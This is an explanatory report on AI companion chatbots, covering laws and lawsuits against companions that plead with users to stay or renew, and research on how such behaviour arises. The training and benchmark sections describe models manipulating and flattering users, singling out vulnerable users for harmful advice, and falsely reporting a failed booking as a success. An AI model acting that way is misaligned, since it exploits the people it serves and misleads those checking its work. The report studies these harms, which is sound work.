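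Two of the more general provisions could matter most for attached adults. One forbids companies from designing or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would clearly cover a cancellation screen that shows a weeping character. Whether it also covers a sentence that a model generates during a chat may depend on how courts interpret "interface".

The other provision would broaden the definition of a vulnerable consumer. Existing law lists age, credulity, and mental or physical infirmity. The proposal would add any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair judgement, which could include a recent bereavement. An AI companion is more likely than a shop to know about a bereavement, because the user may have spent the evening talking to it about the death.

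## What regulators and legislators have done about AI companions

Authorities have acted against AI companion companies mainly over privacy, children's safety and suicide. Failures in these areas are easier to prove than the exploitation of users' attachment. The first US laws on companions dealt with similar concerns. Legislators have since begun to restrict simulated emotion, but mostly for users under 18. Adults still have little specific protection against a companion that begs them to renew a subscription.

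### Complaints, an inquiry and a fine

In January 2025, three campaign groups (the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project) asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They accused its maker, Luka, of misrepresenting research on the app's benefits, designing characters to send very intimate messages early on to get users hooked, and promoting upgrades during emotionally or sexually charged conversations. If this last allegation is true, the timing could fit the definition of exploitation, because the offers reach people when they are least able to reflect. The FTC does not have to act on complaints from the public.

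In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The questions covered how each company makes money from user engagement, develops and approves characters, and tests for harm to children. The answers could show whether any of them has compared different farewell messages and used the one that kept users chatting longest. The FTC did not send orders to Luka, which makes Replika, or MiniMax, which makes Talkie.

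The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, on legal grounds narrower than those concerns. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice, and had no age check even though it said children could not use the app. A company could correct all three failings without changing a character that pleads with users. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained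 its model.

The best-known US court cases concern deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to a Character.AI character. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Matthew and Maria Raine have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the suicide of their son Adam.

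Kentucky's attorney general also sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that its product had exposed children to psychological manipulation, isolation and encouragement to harm themselves. This case is closer to one about attachment, though the alleged injuries again go far beyond an unwanted subscription. The Garcia settlement did not resolve whether a company breaks the law just by encouraging a bond and then charging for it.

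### Reminders and crisis protocols

New York's first AI companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. It prohibits offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, 2025). Companies must also interrupt long sessions with a notice that the user is not talking to a human, according to Flack Broadcasting. These duties apply to adults as well as children.

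California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a crisis protocol, clear disclosure that the companion is AI, and a reminder for children every three hours. TechInformed called California the first state to regulate AI companions, though New York's law took effect earlier. Unlike New York's law, California's lets people sue the company themselves if they can show that a violation injured them.

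Neither law prohibits a companion from saying that it will be lonely. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. A company can therefore comply with the final version by reminding a child that the companion is software, even if the companion continues to plead with the child.

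### Clauses on distress and leaving

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Ten also give minors extra protection, which generally includes reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and techniques that maximise engagement, such as points and rewards. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

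Washington's law contains the most relevant clauses. One requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete their account. This behavior closely matches the emotional-neglect tactic that De Freitas and colleagues found in their audit. Another clause covers requests for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending presented as necessary to maintain the relationship.

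These clauses specify both the display of need and the moment when it affects the user's choice, so a companion could still tell a teenager that it enjoyed hearing about a football match. But a company might argue that "You're leaving already?" expresses surprise rather than distress, so some tactics in the audit could fall outside the clause on leaving.

Connecticut is stricter than Washington. A company can't offer a companion to minors there if it is reasonably foreseeable that the product "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Language models can produce many kinds of reply, so a company may find it hard to show that a prohibited one was unforeseeable. Washington's "reasonable measures" standard leaves more room for an occasional failure.

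The states also differ on whom they protect. Under most of the laws, the extra safeguards apply only if the company knows or has good reason to think a user is under 18. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, though Georgia limits that duty according to the risk of sexually explicit material. In August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules for the state's law.

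### New York's twelve restricted features

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much broader law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate. Brinsa reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave and that use guilt to prolong the conversation.

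The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". Eight concern the companion's apparent feelings or its relationship with the user. The examples in this table do not come from the law.

| Restricted feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the companion is human, alive or "experiences human emotions" | "I was sad all day." |
| Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | "I'm your best friend." |
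| Presenting output as the companion's "personal opinions or emotional appeals" | "Please don't leave me." |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "You're smarter than everyone in your class." |
| Unsolicited questions or remarks about the user's emotions | "Are you still upset with your mum?" |
| Using health or other personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago | "Did you sleep better after yesterday's argument?" |
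| Deceiving minors about the companion's "mechanical and non-sentient nature" | "There's a real mind in here." |
| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general adds them by regulation | None yet |

The other four cover content that promotes suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouragement to keep secrets, withdraw from others or avoid help; engagement optimisation that overrides safety guardrails; and sexually explicit material.

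The law bans only some forms of engagement optimisation. A company can still train its model to lengthen conversations if this doesn't override the safety guardrails, but the restrictions on emotional appeals, flattery and relationships would rule out many of the usual ways of doing so.

The law covers generative AI systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses", not only products sold as companions. It exempts customer-service bots, internal business tools, and efficiency, research or technical assistants. The customer-service and technical exemptions apply only if the chatbot can't discuss anything outside its stated purpose. A general assistant such as ChatGPT therefore appears to be covered, although Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling on this.

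A company may offer the restricted features to a user only if it does not actually know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to determine that the user is not one. A company that never checks a user's age therefore may not offer them, even if it does not know that the user is a minor. If a 15-year-old gets past a proper check and the company has no other knowledge of their age, the company seems to meet both conditions.

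The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, refunds for users, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. To see how penalties could add up, suppose that 1,000 teenagers each say goodbye once to a companion that pleads at the rate in the De Freitas audit, about 8%:

*1,000 × 0.08 × $25,000 = $2 million*

This is a maximum and assumes that a court counts each plea as a separate violation, which the law does not specify. Users can't sue under the law, so its effect will depend heavily on how actively the attorney general's office enforces it.

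The text sets a start date of 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny noted that a news report gave 1 June 2027 instead and that an approval memo might change the date.

California has passed a second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. According to Brinsa, the law generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, whereas New York's definition covers a feature that produces a restricted output "at any point" in an interaction. Operators in California must assess the risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119*. An auditor could repeat the same goodbye hundreds of times and measure how often a companion pleads with the user to stay. But the audit reports are confidential, so parents cannot use them to compare products.

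In Congress, Representative Becca Balint has proposed the Addictive Design Act. According to IANS's *US Bill Targets Addictive AI Chatbots for Minors* (2026), it would bar companies from offering minors features that foster emotional dependence, including avatars and typing bubbles, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected minor. If the 80 pleas in the New York example went to 80 different teenagers, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. Inspectors could easily check for typing bubbles, but removing them would do little to stop a companion from asking a lonely child to keep talking.

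### China's rules on leaving

China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025. The draft barred providers from using "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions, and from designing services to control users psychologically, make them dependent or replace human contact.

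The draft also required providers to give users of emotional companions a convenient way to leave, and barred them from obstructing it. The service had to stop promptly when a user asked it to, whether by pressing a button or typing certain words. A companion that answered a goodbye with "No, you're not going" would have had trouble complying. Unlike most of the American clauses on manipulation, these protections also applied to adults.

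Under the draft, providers would have had to remind users to take a break after more than two hours of continuous chatting, and to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. The draft also told providers to assess users' emotions and dependence and to step in when they found signs of addiction. That might help users who can't cut down, but companies would have to monitor users' emotional states closely, and they could use the same information to choose the best moment to sell.

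The withdrawals that Yuan and colleagues studied show a drawback of regulating companions. The rules may have stopped some manipulation, but providers that closed services before the rules took effect also ended relationships that users valued.

### What EU law covers

The EU has no law specifically for AI companions, but Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data protection law may apply. Of these, the AI Act comes closest to covering a companion's plea. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm".

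Like the test for exploitation, the second condition compares the user's decision with the one they would have made without the manipulation. But requiring significant harm makes the ban much narrower. A lonely adult who pays for one more month out of guilt has been exploited, but a $20 loss is unlikely to count as significant. The case would be stronger if repeated pleas drove someone into debt. Another part of Article 5 bans exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

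The word "purposefully" may also be hard to apply if a model picked up its pleas from fiction and nobody chose them. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, considers existing EU rules insufficient for AI companions and wants the Digital Fairness Act to fill the gap.

### Article 14 of the KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. The name stands for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy", according to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

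Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 covers effects over weeks or months, because a series of harmless-looking messages could gradually create dependence. For example, a companion might tell a child one evening that it missed them, promise the next evening always to be there, and later encourage them to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. Providers would have to assess this risk before launch, when nobody has yet used the product for that long. They would also have to keep monitoring it afterwards, unless they were very small or small businesses.

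Article 14 would also limit memory. By default, a chatbot could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where necessary for safety. It could take account of a suicidal remark from the previous evening, but could not bring up a favourite song to make a subscription offer feel personal. Users would then lose less shared history by changing apps, which would weaken one reason that attached users may accept a higher price. The limit might do less to prevent attachment itself, since memory barely affected attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

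The proposal also covers companions that reach children through other services. A social network, video site or game could not switch on an embedded companion automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and would have to make opting out easy.

Under the Commission's proposal, children under 13 generally could not have a social media account but could use an AI companion if a parent enabled and controlled their access. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, questions this difference, given that 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds in a YouGov survey of 970 French minors said they regularly used AI companions. Members of the European Parliament have proposed a minimum age of 16 for using companions without a parent's consent, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

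These duties would apply unless the provider had established that the user was over 18. The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce them, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* The KIDS Act is still a proposal, so it does not yet prohibit companions from fostering dependence in children.

### One plea, two users

Suppose a companion sends the same message to two subscribers, an adult and a 15-year-old, in 2027, after the new American laws have taken effect: "Your plan ends tomorrow. I'll be so lonely unless you renew." The company has labelled the companion as AI, sends the required reminders and has a crisis protocol.

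| Rule | Adult | 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law and California's SB 243 | Allowed | Allowed |
| New York's S9051B | Banned unless the company has checked the user's age | Banned |
| Washington's law | No specific ban | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent it |
| EU AI Act | Banned if it manipulates the user and significant harm is likely | Same, with a further ban on exploiting the user's age |
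| EU KIDS Act, if adopted as proposed | Not covered once the company has established the user's age | Banned if the design is likely to create emotional dependency |
| China's 2025 draft | Banned if it counts as an emotional trap | Same, and a guardian must have consented to the service |

In the United States, adults have weaker protection than minors against a companion's plea to renew a plan. New York's law would help an adult only if the company had not checked users' ages, so a company that does check can keep showing the plea to adults. A regulator could still argue that the plea was an unfair practice under general consumer law. It would have to show substantial harm that users could not reasonably avoid, even though they could have ignored the plea and let the plan end.

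In Europe, a regulator might call the plea an aggressive practice, but it would first have to show that the user's affection gave the company a position of power. The AI Act's ban on manipulation would probably not apply to a single monthly fee. A regulator could make a stronger case with the company's records, especially if they showed that the plea raised renewals and that many users then asked for refunds.

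The 15-year-old's legal protection depends on the state. In California, SB 243 alone would not stop the message, but SB 1119 could require the company to take measures against it. The message contains at least two features restricted in New York, because it clearly suggests that the companion has emotions and it makes an emotional appeal. New York's attorney general could seek a refund as well as a penalty.

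Washington's clause on spending also applies to the message, which presents renewal as necessary to keep the relationship going. The clause on loneliness applies when the user signals a wish to leave. A message sent automatically before a plan expires might not meet that condition, but the same message sent after the teenager pressed "cancel" would.

Under the KIDS Act, one message probably would not be enough to show that the product was likely to create dependency. Regulators would need to look at the whole design, including how often the companion pleads and whether it presents itself as irreplaceable. The company would struggle to defend the message if its own risk assessment had predicted that teenagers would feel responsible for the character.

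Now suppose the company removes the display of loneliness and writes, "Your plan ends tomorrow. Renew to keep access to your saved chats." The notice gives the user the same practical information. None of the AI companion rules in the table would clearly ban it, though consumer law would still apply to the price and terms.

New York's law bans a companion from telling a 15-year-old, "I'll be lonely until you're back tomorrow," even if the app is free and has no advertising or data collection, in which case there is no commercial exploitation. For minors, the law therefore covers much more than commercial exploitation. It doesn't protect adults who have passed an age check, even when the companion asks them for money.

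### Objections

Critics say the restrictions are too vague for companies to follow. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a child confides in a chatbot and it replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." A company could not be sure whether New York's law treats this reply as support or as banned flattery. The group also asks whether a single unexpected output could make a company liable in New York. In Europe, Roeingh similarly questions where a child's expected attachment ends and emotional dependency begins.

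The examples are a good reason to clarify the broad clauses, which New York's attorney general could do by regulation. They are a weaker objection to a narrow rule such as Washington's. A company can tell that a companion should not claim to feel abandoned when a teenager closes an account, even if it may not know whether praise is excessive. A requirement to take reasonable measures would also give a company a defence for rare stray outputs if it had tested its product and corrected failures.

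The memory restriction is harder to defend. In another of the forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. New York's law might stop the chatbot from using the earlier remark to warn the child. The KIDS Act's safety exception suits this case better. New York could add a similar exception and still stop a companion from using private disclosures to make a plea more persuasive.

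In the United States, opponents also appeal to free speech. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague wording of New York's law raises First Amendment concerns. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, so protecting children does not by itself justify restricting what they may read or play. New York's restriction on a chatbot's "personal opinions" could cover a remark about a novel, which makes it particularly open to challenge.

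A rule about pleas for payment would be easier to defend because American courts give advertising less protection than other speech, and none if it is misleading. But a clearly labelled companion may not mislead anyone, so that argument may not be enough. The Garcia ruling leaves open the argument that a model's output isn't protected speech, though it was an early decision by one judge.

Adults may object to age checks because they don't want to prove who they are to a company that records their most private conversations. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calls age verification an ineffective approach borrowed from social media and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better tools for parents. Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also warns that nearly 100 state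 bills could produce a patchwork of rules.

New York's law addresses part of the privacy objection. Companies must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must also delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it. These safeguards reduce the risk, but users still have to trust the company to follow them. Legislators could avoid the problem by banning pleas for payment to users of any age, since companies would then not need to know how old anyone is.

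Relying on parents has limits too. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, but only 26% of parents thought their child did. Some 42% of parents said they received no support in helping their children with it. Some families may also object to being told how to supervise. Mullin, of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, makes that objection to a federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026).

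The most serious objection is that these laws could take support away from lonely people. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State warned that an earlier version of New York's bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. In the French survey, 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. Some may have no adult they would rather tell. A teenager who asks a chatbot for help after an argument could find it less comforting if it avoids any suggestion of a relationship and can't refer to what they said the day before.

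Experiments support part of this objection, since talking to a companion can relieve loneliness for a while. They don't suggest that the companion has to ask for money or protest when the user leaves to provide that relief. But a cold goodbye upset some people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so legislators have reason to be cautious about removing warmth. New York has restricted much of that warmth for minors, whereas Washington's clauses on loneliness and spending would let a companion comfort a teenager without pressing them to stay.

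## Testing and training models: where needy behaviour comes from and how to reduce it

Washington's law requires companies to take reasonable measures against pleading, and which measures are reasonable depends partly on why a model pleads. A plea may come from the text the model learned to imitate, from a persona that a company or user gave it, from training on users' approval, or from training that rewards long chats and return visits. More than one of these sources may contribute to the same reply.

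### Where a model picks up a plea

A language model first learns to predict text written by people, including novels and scripts in which characters often beg when someone is about to leave them. Some companion companies want more fiction in their training data. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains that the company behind the companion app Chai trained its model further on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue had made its replies "bland and uninteresting". A model trained this way may protest at a goodbye simply because characters in its training data did.

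A persona is a set of instructions that the model reads before the conversation, such as "you are a jealous boyfriend". The character the model plays can shift during a chat without anyone asking. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Christina Lu and others, who found that models drift from their usual assistant persona when users press them about their own nature or disclose emotional vulnerability. A lonely user may therefore meet a clingier character than a cheerful user does.

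Training on approval ratings, such as a thumbs-up, makes a model more likely to write replies that people rate well. If enough people approve of "I missed you today", the model will write it more often, whether or not anyone at the company wanted that.

Engagement optimisation uses what people do rather than what they say they like. Users who stay out of guilt look the same in a message count as users who stay because a reply delighted them, so engagement is a worse guide than approval to whether a reply was good for the user, though approval has problems too.

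Besides removing the persona, a company can test its model on the same goodbye messages before and after each stage of training to find out which source of needy behaviour matters most. Outsiders rarely have access to the earlier versions.

### A toy example with two farewells

Suppose a user writes "Good night" and the model drafts two replies. 5% of users send another message after "Sleep well!", and 20% do after "Please don't go yet, I get so lonely". A reward of 1 when the user writes again and 0 otherwise would average 0.05 for the first reply and 0.20 for the second, so training on it would favour the plea, even if the other 80% of users disliked being begged to stay.

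The company doesn't have to retrain the model for this to matter. It can generate several drafts each time and send the one with the highest score. If one draft in ten contains a plea, and a plea always scores highest, the share of farewells that plead is:

*1 − 0.9ᴺ, where N is the number of drafts*

The share of farewells that contain a plea is 10% with one draft, 34% with four and 81% with sixteen. The share rises because the scoring system selects drafts with pleas, even though the model writes them no more often.

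A reward that also counts tomorrow's messages could reverse the choice. Suppose a user who stays sends three more messages tonight, and a user who comes back tomorrow sends twenty. The plea gains 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 messages tonight. It reduces the two-day total if it lowers the chance of a return by more than 0.45 ÷ 20, or 2.25 percentage points. But if guilt brings people back, counting tomorrow's messages makes the plea even more attractive to the company.

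### Chai's experiments on real users

Irvine and colleagues tested this kind of selection on Chai's customers. They took chats from the app and labelled each chatbot reply by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. They then trained a small model, called a reward model, to predict that label from the recent conversation. The app generated four replies at a time and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

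A reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies made conversations 51% longer than they were without one. The largest gain the team reports is 70%. Using more data and generating more candidate replies both helped, although generating more candidates cost more to run. Conversation length also depended on factors unrelated to affection. For example, delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%.

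Irvine and colleagues ultimately aimed to improve retention rather than just lengthen chats, because they describe retention as the measure companies usually want to optimise. They followed groups of new users for 30 days and compared three reward models with no reward model. The first predicted whether the user would keep chatting, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new version, and the third whether both would happen.

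| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, an increase of 30.3% would bring that to about 13%.

The reward that lengthened chats most did the least to bring users back. A company that cares about subscriptions therefore has a reason not to reward length alone. This fits the later experiment in which a plea added little time to the chat and made readers want to quit.

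Irvine and colleagues did not analyse what the favoured replies said, so the study does not show whether they were needier, funnier, more sexual or more coherent. The paper is also a company's account of its own product, and some of its results are still given as the placeholder "X". But the company released its models and data, so another team could feed pairs of farewells to a Chai reward model and see which it scores higher.

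The experiments are old and used GPT-J, a model far weaker than today's. The best recent evidence about Chai is the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, where Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that produced any. Chai may have stopped training this way by then, or its reward models may never have scored pleas highly. An engagement reward trains a model to plead only if pleading keeps that app's users engaged.

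### Learning which users to manipulate

Users can mark down replies they dislike, which seems to make their approval a safer training target. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users reward replies that are bad for them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other models play the users and rate its replies. They trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the process with new ones.

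In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds. In another setting, a chatbot's attempt to book a ticket failed. Users marked it down for admitting the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to use details in users' backgrounds to identify the susceptible ones, and it encouraged them while advising the others properly. It could give opposite advice to two people whose messages differed only in how dependent they seemed.

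If companions learned to plead this way, most audits would miss it. Suppose a model pleads only with the 2% of users most likely to give in, at half of their goodbyes. The average rate across users is 1%, but an auditor who always plays a cheerful stranger will see no pleas, however often they repeat the test.

The usual fixes only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task it led the chatbot to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to spot than a lie. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no problem. Reading the models' written reasoning did not help much either, because the models nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

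All the users in this study were simulated, and the researchers decided what would win their approval. None of the settings involved a companion, a goodbye or a purchase. The study therefore shows what this kind of training can produce when some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users do. Chandra and others (2026), cited by Singh and colleagues, have since used a mathematical model to argue that sustained flattery could draw even a perfectly rational user into delusion. That work is theoretical too, and the closest thing to a test on the public happened by accident.

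### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked good alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Memory of past chats seemed to make the problem worse in some cases.

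Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Two days later it changed the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the old version. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

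The episode supports Williams and colleagues' claims that training on user approval can pull a model towards replies that are bad for people, and that ordinary tests can miss this. It is weaker evidence about neediness, since a model can flatter without seeming lonely. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI, however, said user ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

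The company promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good. At the time, its research on emotional reliance was not part of the release process. In October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

### Tests with a single message

Researchers outside the companies have built their own benchmarks, tests that send many models the same messages and score the replies. For *DarkBench* (2025), Kran, Nguyen and colleagues wrote 660 prompts meant to draw out six kinds of manipulation. One category, "user retention", covers attempts to befriend the user, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. Three AI models scored the replies, and human experts reviewed samples.

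On average, the 14 models tested showed this behaviour in 77% of the relevant conversations, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current models. They show that a model can be friendly without often pretending to be human. Claude 3 Opus scored 84% for user retention but only 14% for presenting itself as a person.

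For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) listed behaviours from 53 Reddit posts about AI companions, such as naming the AI or preferring it to people. They used AI models to write 368 messages that expressed these behaviours. Another model, Qwen-3, then judged whether each reply to the messages encouraged companionship or set a boundary.

All four models encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist when users treated it as a friend or partner, but among the least likely to set boundaries when users disclosed loneliness, grief or mental illness. OpenAI's o3-mini did better on those disclosures. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. Singh and colleagues note that a later version of the study, which included GPT-5 mini, reached the same general conclusion.

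INTIMA counts a follow-up question as a way to retain the user when it goes beyond what they needed to know. Some of these questions are meant to keep the user talking, but many are ordinary kindness, so a high score does not prove manipulation. The original study also relied on one judge and one reply per prompt. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the test with three AI judges, which all gave different answers in only about 1.6% of cases. That makes the scores more dependable, but agreement among AI judges does not show whether a person would feel pressured.

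### Tests with longer conversations

A single-message test can't show how a model behaves once a relationship seems to have formed. Singh and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, AnthroBench, which measured 14 human-like behaviours in five-turn conversations. For nine of them, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn. The measurements were also checked against the reactions of 1,101 people, which few of these tests do.

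Singh and colleagues' benchmark, CoMPASS, tests chatbots in conversations of up to 12 turns. An AI model plays one of four users, such as Ray, a 58-year-old widower who begins with small talk. In some conversations Ray behaves normally throughout. In others he starts to treat the chatbot as a person, declares his affection for it, lets it make his decisions, or does all three, and he continues when the chatbot objects. Two AI judges score each of the chatbot's replies from 0 (sets a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages him).

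The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models that were free to use in April 2026. The table gives the main judge's average across all conditions.

| Model | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 |
| Older Grok Fast | 0.99 |

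Models from the same company scored alike, whatever their size. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that later training choices matter more than scale, and that companies could therefore reduce the behaviour. This is plausible, but four companies are a small sample, and their initial training data also differs.

No human scored the replies. The main judge was a Claude model, which also played the users, and Claude models came out best. The second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models almost identically, which counts against simple favouritism. The judges' scores differed more on the size of the gaps between models. The highest average was 7.1 times the lowest in the first judge's scores and 2.4 times in the second's. For each model, the researchers also compared each kind of pressure with normal conversation. The first judge's scores rose significantly in 22 of these 24 comparisons,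 and the second's in only 12. The ranking is therefore much better supported than any claim about how far a model gave in.

Twelve turns is also short for a relationship. In one trial run of 36 turns, the older Grok model called the user "my beloved" and pledged its "unwavering devotion". A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests the 12-turn test may understate what happens over months.

CoMPASS's main weakness as a test for exploitation is that the user always acts first, so a companion that begs a contented user to stay could still score well. The scoring guide mentions distress at the end of a session only as part of one of seven measures. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) comes closer to measuring exploitation. Its section on emotional dependence checks separately whether a model expresses longing, asks the user to come back or undermines other relationships,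 and it tests ten models with both adults and teenagers. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation over several turns, scores both emotional blackmail and hints that the user can rely only on the AI.

Companies could also score well on these tests just by making their models cold. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to prevent this by scoring warmth separately from substance, such as knowing when to challenge someone. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom despite being the most immersive. That result matters for companion apps because most of the other tests examine general assistants in their default state.

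### What developers say they train for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and neither users nor developers (outside companies that build on OpenAI's models) can override them. OpenAI's other instructions come next, followed by the developer's and then the user's.

In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", to its Model Spec. Under this section, models should avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance, according to a summary by OpenAI's Jason Wolfe quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. On paper, a companion app built on an OpenAI model therefore can't instruct its character to make users feel guilty about seeing friends. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* adds that models should encourage teenagers to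 seek trusted support offline when a conversation becomes risky.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". If followed, this commitment would rule out the reward in the toy example. But "non-beneficial" leaves room for judgement, because someone at the company has to decide which extra time benefits the user.

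The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 similarly tells Claude not to optimise for engagement or reliance, but accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. That allows for a user who is attached and glad of it. A commenter on *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* objected to a stricter instruction, that Claude should not "allow" users to become emotionally attached at all, out of concern for users who have no other relationships. The objection is fair, because the instruction treats a bond as a harm in itself.

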